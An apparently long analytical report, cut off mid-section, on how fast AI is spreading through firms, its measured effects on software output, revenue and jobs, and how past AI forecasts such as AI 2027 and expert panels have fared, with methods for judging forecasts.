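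Between the two changes, the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 points in just under 11 months. If it keeps following an S-shaped curve at that pace, half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2028 and nine in ten by mid-2033. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projects slower growth across its members, from 20.3% of firms in 2025 to about 45% by 2030.

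Other surveys from around the end of 2025 give much higher figures, partly because they count workers instead of firms. The second row comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, and the other rows come from Allen.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 18% |
| The same survey, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
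| Workers who said they used generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers whose firms used AI, according to executives | 78% |

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI most, so giving them more weight raises the figure from 18% to 32%. The 78% figure also gives large firms more weight, so the difference between 32% and 78% must have another cause. Allen suggests that people answering the Census Bureau may count only substantial use, while executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

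Even where people use AI, they often use it little. In the workers' survey, 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that they personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled an executive's speed during those hours, a 40-hour week would yield less than 4% more work.

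These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that individuals would take up AI much sooner than organisations would change around it. They also fit the rapid-automation view, which does not require outside firms to adopt AI first. The measured-trend view is the most accurate here, but only over short periods. In late 2025, just over 20% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper.

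### More agents, but no more firms reporting profits

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI at their organisations (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share whose companies were using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 37% attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

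Tinkoff and colleagues asked both whether AI had affected profit and by how much. The yes-or-no answers can miss growth at companies that had already reported a gain, but the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant stayed at about 6%. Some of the benefit may have gone to customers through lower prices or to employees who finish early, and agents deployed in the spring had little time to affect company accounts by June.

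Nearly three-quarters of the respondents in that top 6% said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This supports Narayanan's argument, based on the electrification of factories, that the gains arrive after reorganisation. But the group has only 92 members, and profitable companies may find it easier to pay for a redesign.

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is about 0.5% a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate but far too little to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

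### Where software companies lose the gain

The path from AI use to output is easiest to follow in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the company's shared code.

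The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase.

| Comparison | Growth in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Company average before the target and in April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI | 1.72 times |
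| The same, without changes that affected everybody in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Two stricter methods, which use only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison | 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither clearly different from no effect |

He and his colleagues prefer the 1.46 figure. They think the stricter methods understate the effect because those methods attribute the company-wide surge in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours account for at most a fifth of the gain.

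The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, AI raised output by only about 12% in code repositories from before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones. The 12% gain is too small to distinguish from no effect. The weaker result for older code matters for banks, insurers and other firms that run on old systems.

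The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating review. AI checked 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

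In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and also examined four large app marketplaces.

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Coding activity, measured by saved changes | 180% |
| Number of projects | 50% |
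| Software releases | 30% |
| Total use of apps | None |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to weak links, the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This is the same kind of quantity as σ in Kwa's formula, and so low a value means that extra AI work makes up poorly for a shortage of human work. A simple formula with that elasticity shows what follows. Let *A* be the amount of coding and *H* the human work around it, both equal to 1 before AI, and suppose that they start out equally important:

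$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

*Y* is finished software. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

| Coding | Finished software if human work stays the same | Finished software if AI expands that work equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 2 times |
| 2.8 times (the measured increase) | 1.24 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 10 times |

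The formula gives a 24% gain, compared with the 30% increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. Under the same formula, further improvement in coding alone would add almost nothing. But if AI took over the remaining steps, output could rise suddenly after years of small gains.

Both sides expect small gains as long as people have to do the remaining steps, but they disagree about whether AI will take over those steps. The shift in code review is modest evidence against the slow-adoption view, because one company handed much of that work from people to AI, and reorganised its work around the change, in less than a year.

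People's limited time for apps may also explain why app use did not rise, since a new app may only take users from an old one. MIT Sloan adds that user reviews did not increase either. But app stores miss software that companies write for themselves, which may still be useful. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents.

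### What AI companies' revenue can show

AI suppliers' revenue can grow much faster than their customers' output. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of the spending came from developers who switched from Cursor, a rival tool whose cost the study could not include. The spending was still small compared with an engineer's salary, so it may have been good value, but the company's output can't be inferred from what it paid Anthropic.

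Todd calculates that revenue across the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year in early 2026. He considers revenue the hardest measure of AI progress to game, because customers have to pay. He also thinks competition keeps prices below what AI is worth to them. Both are good reasons to believe customers find AI useful.

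The most recent figures are less certain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company will have earned less than that over the past twelve months. In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither report was based on published accounts.

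Even if both are right, the two companies' sales come to only about $135 billion a year, roughly 0.14% of a $100 trillion world economy. Spending on that scale does not require AI that can do most jobs. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. It is also hard to tell from payments whether AI replaced a worker, helped one, or did something nobody had previously paid for.

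The slow-adoption view implies nothing specific about AI companies' revenue, so rapid growth from a small base is compatible with it. Continued growth would eventually count against it. If the $135 billion quadrupled each year for three more years, it would exceed $8.6 trillion. Customers could hardly spend that much on software tools alone, so much of it would probably have to come from money they now spend on wages.

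### What has happened to jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers.

| Effect of AI on employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

AI use spread widely between the two periods, but firms were no more likely to report an effect on jobs. A firm with three employees counts as much in these percentages as one with 10,000, so large cuts at a few big companies could barely change them. In McKinsey's survey, which includes many more large organisations, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year.

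A year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction, but fewer than half as many later reported one. Now 39% expect one. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stays the same, about 17% will report one in 2027.

Surveys of existing staff can also miss people firms never hired. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. If larger firms behave similarly, young people looking for their first job would be affected first.

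The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first described such a pattern in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap need not change total employment much. If workers of that age made up 8% of an occupation, losing 19% of them would shrink it by only 1.5%.

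Researchers often ask a language model which jobs are exposed to AI. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that increasing the randomness of the model's answers changed its label for more than 20% of tasks. The labels also implied much more exposure than people's actual use of Claude did. Random errors would blur the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs, so they are unlikely to have created the gap among young workers. A consistent error would be more serious, for instance if the labels tracked some other feature shared by the jobs labelled as exposed.

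Remote work is one such feature, because AI helps most with computer work, which people can often do from home. If managers found it hard to train beginners remotely and hired experienced people instead, young workers would lose ground in the exposed jobs even without AI. But remote work spread in 2020, more than two years before the decline that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues described. They also reported in their 2025 paper that the pattern persisted when they left out jobs that people can do remotely. This evidence weakens the remote-work explanation but does not prove that AI caused the gap. Higher interest rates and a slump in hiring after the pandemic also affected young office workers in those years.

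If AI is the cause of the gap among one group of young workers, it is already changing who gets hired in some occupations, sooner than a forecast of decades might suggest. That doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow change across the economy. Those who forecast rapid automation expect most job losses to come after AI has automated research. In their joint statement of November 2025, both sides expected people to still be doing most work in early 2029, so small effects on employment in 2026 are consistent with both views.

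### Why weak effects today are poor evidence about automated research

Suppose someone thinks the rapid-automation and slow-adoption views are equally likely. She judges that there was a 90% chance of seeing very small effects on employment in 2026 if the rapid-automation view is right, and a 98% chance if the slow-adoption view is right. After seeing those small effects, she should lower her probability for rapid automation only from 50% to 48%. The same observation would be much stronger evidence against a forecast that AI would have replaced a tenth of office workers by 2026.

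Under the research-first forecast, small effects are likely because few people work in AI research. If AI tripled the output of 10,000 researchers in a workforce of 160 million, national productivity figures would hardly move, even though those researchers might be building systems that later change the whole economy. AI companies also use their newest models before selling them, and firms need time to adopt what they buy. The records from He and colleagues end in April 2026 and McKinsey's survey ends in June, so neither covers the models that AI companies released that autumn.

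Weak effects count against the claim that high benchmark scores soon turn into output everywhere. They also bear on one step of the research-first argument, because AI companies write software and face some of the same bottlenecks as other software firms. Anthropic, for example, has to check the extra code its engineers now produce, and its researchers have to wait for chips. The shrinking of gains between writing code and releasing finished software is therefore a better reason than the lack of layoffs in other industries to doubt that AI research will accelerate rapidly.

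## How earlier forecasts have turned out

The main events in these forecasts have yet to happen, but forecasters on every side also made predictions for 2025 and 2026, and many of those can now be checked. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred, while panels of experts underestimated how fast AI would master benchmarks.

### How the *AI 2027* team graded its scenario

The AI Futures Project included many numerical predictions in *AI 2027* so that people could check it. In February 2026, the team graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it expressed actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Averaged by category, the pace was between 58% and 66%, and the team settled on about 65%.

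| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | The path in the team's forecasting model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
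| 80% time horizon | The path on the team's published graph, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

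By August 2026 the estimate had risen. Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At a pace of 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's study was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips. The scenario's figure, a 1.9-fold speed-up from AI by the end of 2026, covers only software research. If chips accounted for half of progress, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast, more than the scenario's 1.9, for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

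The first two results average many measures and the third uses only one, so together they don't show reality speeding up from 65% to more than 100%. On some other measures, the scenario is still ahead of reality. In February the team noted that its model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours in early 2026, and two further doublings by December would bring the horizon to only 16 hours. Revenue, however, appears to be ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026. Unconfirmed reports from that summer and autumn put both OpenAI and Anthropic above that figure.

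The descriptive predictions are harder to score, but many were good. The team expected AI agents in 2025 to be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and expected companies to find uses for them anyway. It expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later judged the real lead to be no more than two months. It correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development in early 2026. In its scenario, China merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project in the middle of that year, but by August the team had seen no sign of this.

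Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a large part of why people took *AI 2027* seriously. One of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, writing in Astral Codex Ten, considers the 2021 forecast remarkably accurate. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a flood of AI-written propaganda, which did not come.

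### The trouble with grading oneself

The team decided which predictions to count, how to group them and what had happened, and each decision affects the result. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team chose the lower category average because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it did not want one topic to dominate. In August it dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was far off. Dropping them makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means that the August figure covers a different set of predictions from the February one.

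Some quantities have no agreed value even after the forecast date has passed. A critic writing on Second Thoughts challenged the 65% figure, pointing to the score of only 17% for AI's effect on research speed. One of the graders replied that the score was low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. In a hypothetical example, a scenario predicts that AI's speed-up of research will rise from 1.10 to 1.30 in a year, but the forecasters later decide that it rose from 1.02 to 1.12. Progress was then 10% of the predicted pace if measured from the original starting point (0.02 out of 0.20), but 50% if measured from the revised one (0.10 out of 0.20).

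Because there are few categories, leaving one out can change the average considerably. If five categories averaged 60% and one of them was at 17%, excluding it would raise the average to 71%.

None of this suggests that the team graded itself too generously. Its first grade was unfavourable, it published the spreadsheet, and it named its worst error in August, which concerned how prominent AI would be in opinion polls. But Naam, an outsider with other priorities, judges the same months very differently. Naam scores the scenario on the length of tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google, and finds it far too fast, by a growing margin.

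### Forecasters who expected too little

The best record of more cautious opinion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month or so. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy researchers, along with 58 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public.

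The panel's benchmark forecasts have been too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded from recent results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that ran in April and May, the panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, and AI had nearly reached that level by the end of May. That month METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In the same survey, panellists raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, compared with the summer of 2025.

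The panel still expects AGI to arrive late. Its median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, they imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. The definition is also demanding, since AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

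A technical objection to the institute's reporting affects some of its other results. In a question about slow, medium and fast scenarios, the institute asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each one, then reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that a predicted share of the panel is different from a scenario's probability. Somebody who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30%", and so does somebody who is 99% sure. Their answers don't show how likely either person thinks the slow scenario is.

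Progress on benchmarks has been easy to underestimate because scores rise slowly, then fast. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were updating their safety report after nine months. The table gives the leading scores they cite.

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% |
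| FrontierMath (problems that take mathematicians hours or days) | 10% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 75% | 85% |

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched an even harder tier of FrontierMath, which experts had designed to be out of reach. The best model at the time solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

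Some forecasts were too high, though. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. Faults in the test probably explain part of the miss. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems in early 2026 and found, according to The Decoder, that at least 59.4% of those audited had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If correct answers to those problems always failed, an AI that had never seen the test could score no more than 84%. The faults do not explain why the best score in mid-2025 was only 74.5%, well below that ceiling.

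### Company leaders and sceptics

Leaders of AI companies have tended to predict advances too early. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a little over 80% of the company's own accepted code. Most companies are well behind Anthropic. *2025 in AI predictions* collects other forecasts. It marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would produce a theorem-proving AI as good as he was by the end of that year, but it did not.

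Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches top experts across fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. At the end of November 2026, the deadline was months away and Amodei said that no AI could yet develop its successor. If the date passes without such a system, Anthropic will have been too confident. That would be only weak evidence for the 6% estimate, since someone who gave the prediction a 30% chance would also have expected it to fail.

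A forecast can be too early and still be right about what AI can do. One forecaster in the 2025 collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, meaning one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. None did. But in November 2026 Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof that a computer can check line by line. If the proof stands, the forecast was about a year too early for an event that many mathematicians would have placed decades away.

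Forecasts about AI persuasion have fared poorly on both sides. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to have no meaningful advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't plainly against the giver's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes it look much weaker. Kokotajlo had expected persuasive AI to fill the world with propaganda, but it has so far had less effect than he predicted.

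### How the medians have moved

Newspapers have exaggerated how much forecasters' medians have moved. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. When *AI 2027* came out, its team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, as a note since added to it explains, but their medians were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and others compared the old most likely year with new medians, so part of the delay they reported came from switching statistics.

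The table lists the two milestones separately. The April 2025 dates for coding are for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder that replaced it.

| Date of forecast | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland | All white-collar work: Kokotajlo | All white-collar work: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
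| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the team switched to a third milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, but its 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 can still be compared with earlier forecasts. The median dates for white-collar work moved later by two to four years during 2025, and then earlier by more than that.

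Over a longer period, the forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was around 2070. By early 2020 it was 2050, and by November of that year it was 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. In 2022 it was 2050, and he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has been steadier. Its median for general AI was around 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a median of 2030 from a combination of Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. In July 2026 Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". Those dates are four years apart only because the two questions define general AI differently. The later milestone requires, among other things,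 a robot that can put together a model car. The steadiness of Metaculus's median is not evidence that it is right, because a crowd's median moves less than one person's forecast as individual changes of mind partly cancel out.

### Whether the changes show learning or noise

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and some revisions have clear causes. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively, after METR revised its test and measured three new models. The AI Futures Project also gives a less solid reason. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. His forecast moved by about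 a year and a half in total, so perhaps a third of the change came from replacing one guess with another.

Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 during 2025 also had mixed causes. One was METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. Others were corrections to the team's original model and early results from its replacement, which reflect changes in the forecasters' methods rather than new evidence about AI. In August 2026 he judged that his 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder had been right to favor 2030 over his model's December 2028. Three months later he expected an even more capable system in 2027.

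There is a way to test whether a forecaster moves too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin set it out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It applies to the probability *p* of a fixed event, such as AI doing all white-collar work before 2028. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. They measure movement by squaring each change in *p*. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the two should match on average:

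$$E\big[(p_2 - p_1)^2\big] = p_1(1-p_1) - E\big[p_2(1-p_2)\big]$$

*E* means the average over everything the forecaster might learn next. The rule holds because a good forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next change. If she expected to be at 60% next month, she should already be at 60%. Suppose she is at 50% and the next piece of news will move her to 70% or 30% with equal chances. The squared change is 0.2² = 0.04 either way. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04. Someone who keeps making large changes to a forecast without becoming more certain is reacting to noise.

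Now take a forecaster who goes from 20% to 50%, then 10%, then 60%.

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The squared changes add up to 0.50, but uncertainty has risen by 0.08. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 20% should average a total of only 0.16, even when the question is followed until it is resolved.

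A calibrated forecaster can still produce a path like this, because the rule holds only on average and she will sometimes get a run of contradictory news. The same logic limits how often this can happen. Her forecast should rise from 20% to 50% at most two times in five, because half of the forecasts that reach 50% have to come true and only a fifth of those that start at 20% do. By similar reasoning, the chance of then falling to 10% is at most five in nine, and the chance of climbing from there to 60% is at most one in six. The chance of all three moves is therefore at most 1 in 27. Among a hundred calibrated forecasters, up to three or four could show such a path by luck, and they are the ones people would notice. A fair test needs many questions from the same forecaster, ideally on subjects where one surprise doesn't change all the answers.

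Kokotajlo's record is less erratic than this example. At the start of 2025 his median for AGI was in 2027, so he gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. He has not published every later probability for that date, but suppose it fell to 20% and then returned to 50% in November 2026. A calibrated forecaster's probability could fall and recover like this up to a quarter of the time. Part of the recovery might also come from a change in what was being forecast. In August the team announced that its forecasts now assumed development as fast as technically feasible, and admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Anyone who had previously allowed for a government slowdown would then have given AGI a higher chance of arriving before 2028 without learning anything new about AI.

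Zvi makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the forecasters who changed their minds in November had moved too little before. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in documents about Claude Opus 5.5, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had described the acceleration in public. Zvi thinks most of the change was people "fixing their failure to update previously". If so, an observer could have predicted which way they would move, which is also a fault, even in a forecaster who never moves too far. The forecasters could answer that AI companies have incentives to exaggerate, so it was reasonable to wait for METR.

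A forecaster can also learn from evidence that barely moves their median date, because the same evidence can make both very early and very late dates less likely. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress had not been unusually fast. The post also sees a reasonable case for raising the chance that it happens by 2033, because METR's fast trend had continued.

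### What a record on benchmarks can show

A good record of predicting next year's test scores is evidence that a forecaster understands how quickly models improve, but it is weaker evidence that they understand what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath. But it points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to automation can expect scores to rise quickly and automation to be slow. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded.

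Suppose a forecast of sweeping automation requires that test scores keep rising quickly, that higher scores let AI take over research, and that automated research then transforms the rest of the economy. A reader who gives the first step a 60% chance, and each later step a 50% chance if the earlier ones happen, gives the whole forecast a 15% chance. A perfect record of predicting benchmark scores might raise the first step to 95%, but the whole forecast would rise only to 24%, because that record is evidence only for the first step.

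The main camps agreed in their joint statement that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so success on those benchmarks also does little to show which camp is right.

Forecasters have made fewer predictions about AI's effect on research, which test the second step more directly. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to accelerate by, for example, more than a factor of three under several hypothetical conditions. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a factor of around two, so that question is still open, and the samples are too small to represent either group.

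A more direct test will come at the end of 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by then. The AI Futures team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Unless companies deliberately slow down, these forecasts cannot both be right. But if AI keeps doubling the pace of research that year without replacing the researchers, the two sides would still disagree about whether it is "meaningfully" self-improving.

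## Tests for telling an extrapolation from a story

Some of these disputes will be settled by the end of 2027, but people have to decide sooner how seriously to take the forecasts. Six questions help to distinguish a forecast that extends evidence from one that is mainly a plausible story.

1. Can anyone score the claim?
2. How much of the answer comes from data, and how much from assumptions?
3. Does the model reproduce the past?
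4. Does each link in the chain have its own evidence?
5. Do present observations fit this forecast better than its rivals?
6. Would the same standard pass the opposite forecast?

A forecast can do badly on all six and still come true. The answers only indicate how much support it has now.

### Can anyone score the claim?

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a milestone, a date, a probability and any conditions. For example, "There is a 70% chance that half of American firms will tell the Census Bureau they use AI by the end of 2028" can be scored, whereas "AI will soon transform work" lacks a measurable milestone, a specific date and a probability.

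One result rarely settles who is the better forecaster. Suppose one person gave an event a 70% chance and another gave it 20%. The result favors the first person by a factor of 3.5 (0.7/0.2) if the event happens, and the second by a factor of about 2.7 (0.8/0.3) if it doesn't.

A long track record would reveal more, but Sarma and colleagues point out that none exists for AGI, a one-time event that has not happened. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. Their own review also needs some caution because it is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of its text, which the RAND team then checked and revised.

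A precise question can also miss what people care about. Forecasting websites need verifiable criteria, so they define AGI more narrowly than most surveys do. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the websites' forecast dates earlier, because a narrower target is easier to reach.

### How much comes from data?

One test is to change each of a model's settings within a range that an informed critic would accept, and see how far the forecast date moves. If replacing one guess with another moves the date by years, the date mostly reflects the guess. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

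Older forecasting models had a similar weakness. Some predicted when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation the human brain performs, and those estimates differ by orders of magnitude. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold difference in the estimated computation required shifts the forecast by 1.3 to 1.7 years, and a thousandfold difference shifts it by four to five years. If growth slows, these shifts become larger.

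Equations can make such guesses look like measurements. Suppose a simulation runs 10,000 times, and its dates have a standard deviation of three years. Random variation between runs then leaves an error of only about two weeks in the median. The programmer could truthfully report a median of March 2029, but a different reasonable curve might give 2034.

titotal objected to *AI 2027* partly for this reason. Physicists want a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before they base decisions on a model, and titotal found neither. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answer that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes combined with a model are better than vibes alone. They add that a model makes predictions about the near future, such as next year's time horizons, which people can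 check before AGI arrives.

The episode supports the team's decision to publish. titotal could find a mistake in the code because the team had released it, and the team paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for their corrections. An intuition can't be checked for errors in this way. But beating unaided intuition is a low standard, and a model whose builders choose its settings by intuition can make that intuition look more authoritative than it is. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a range of dates and marking which settings are guesses.

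### Does the model reproduce the past?

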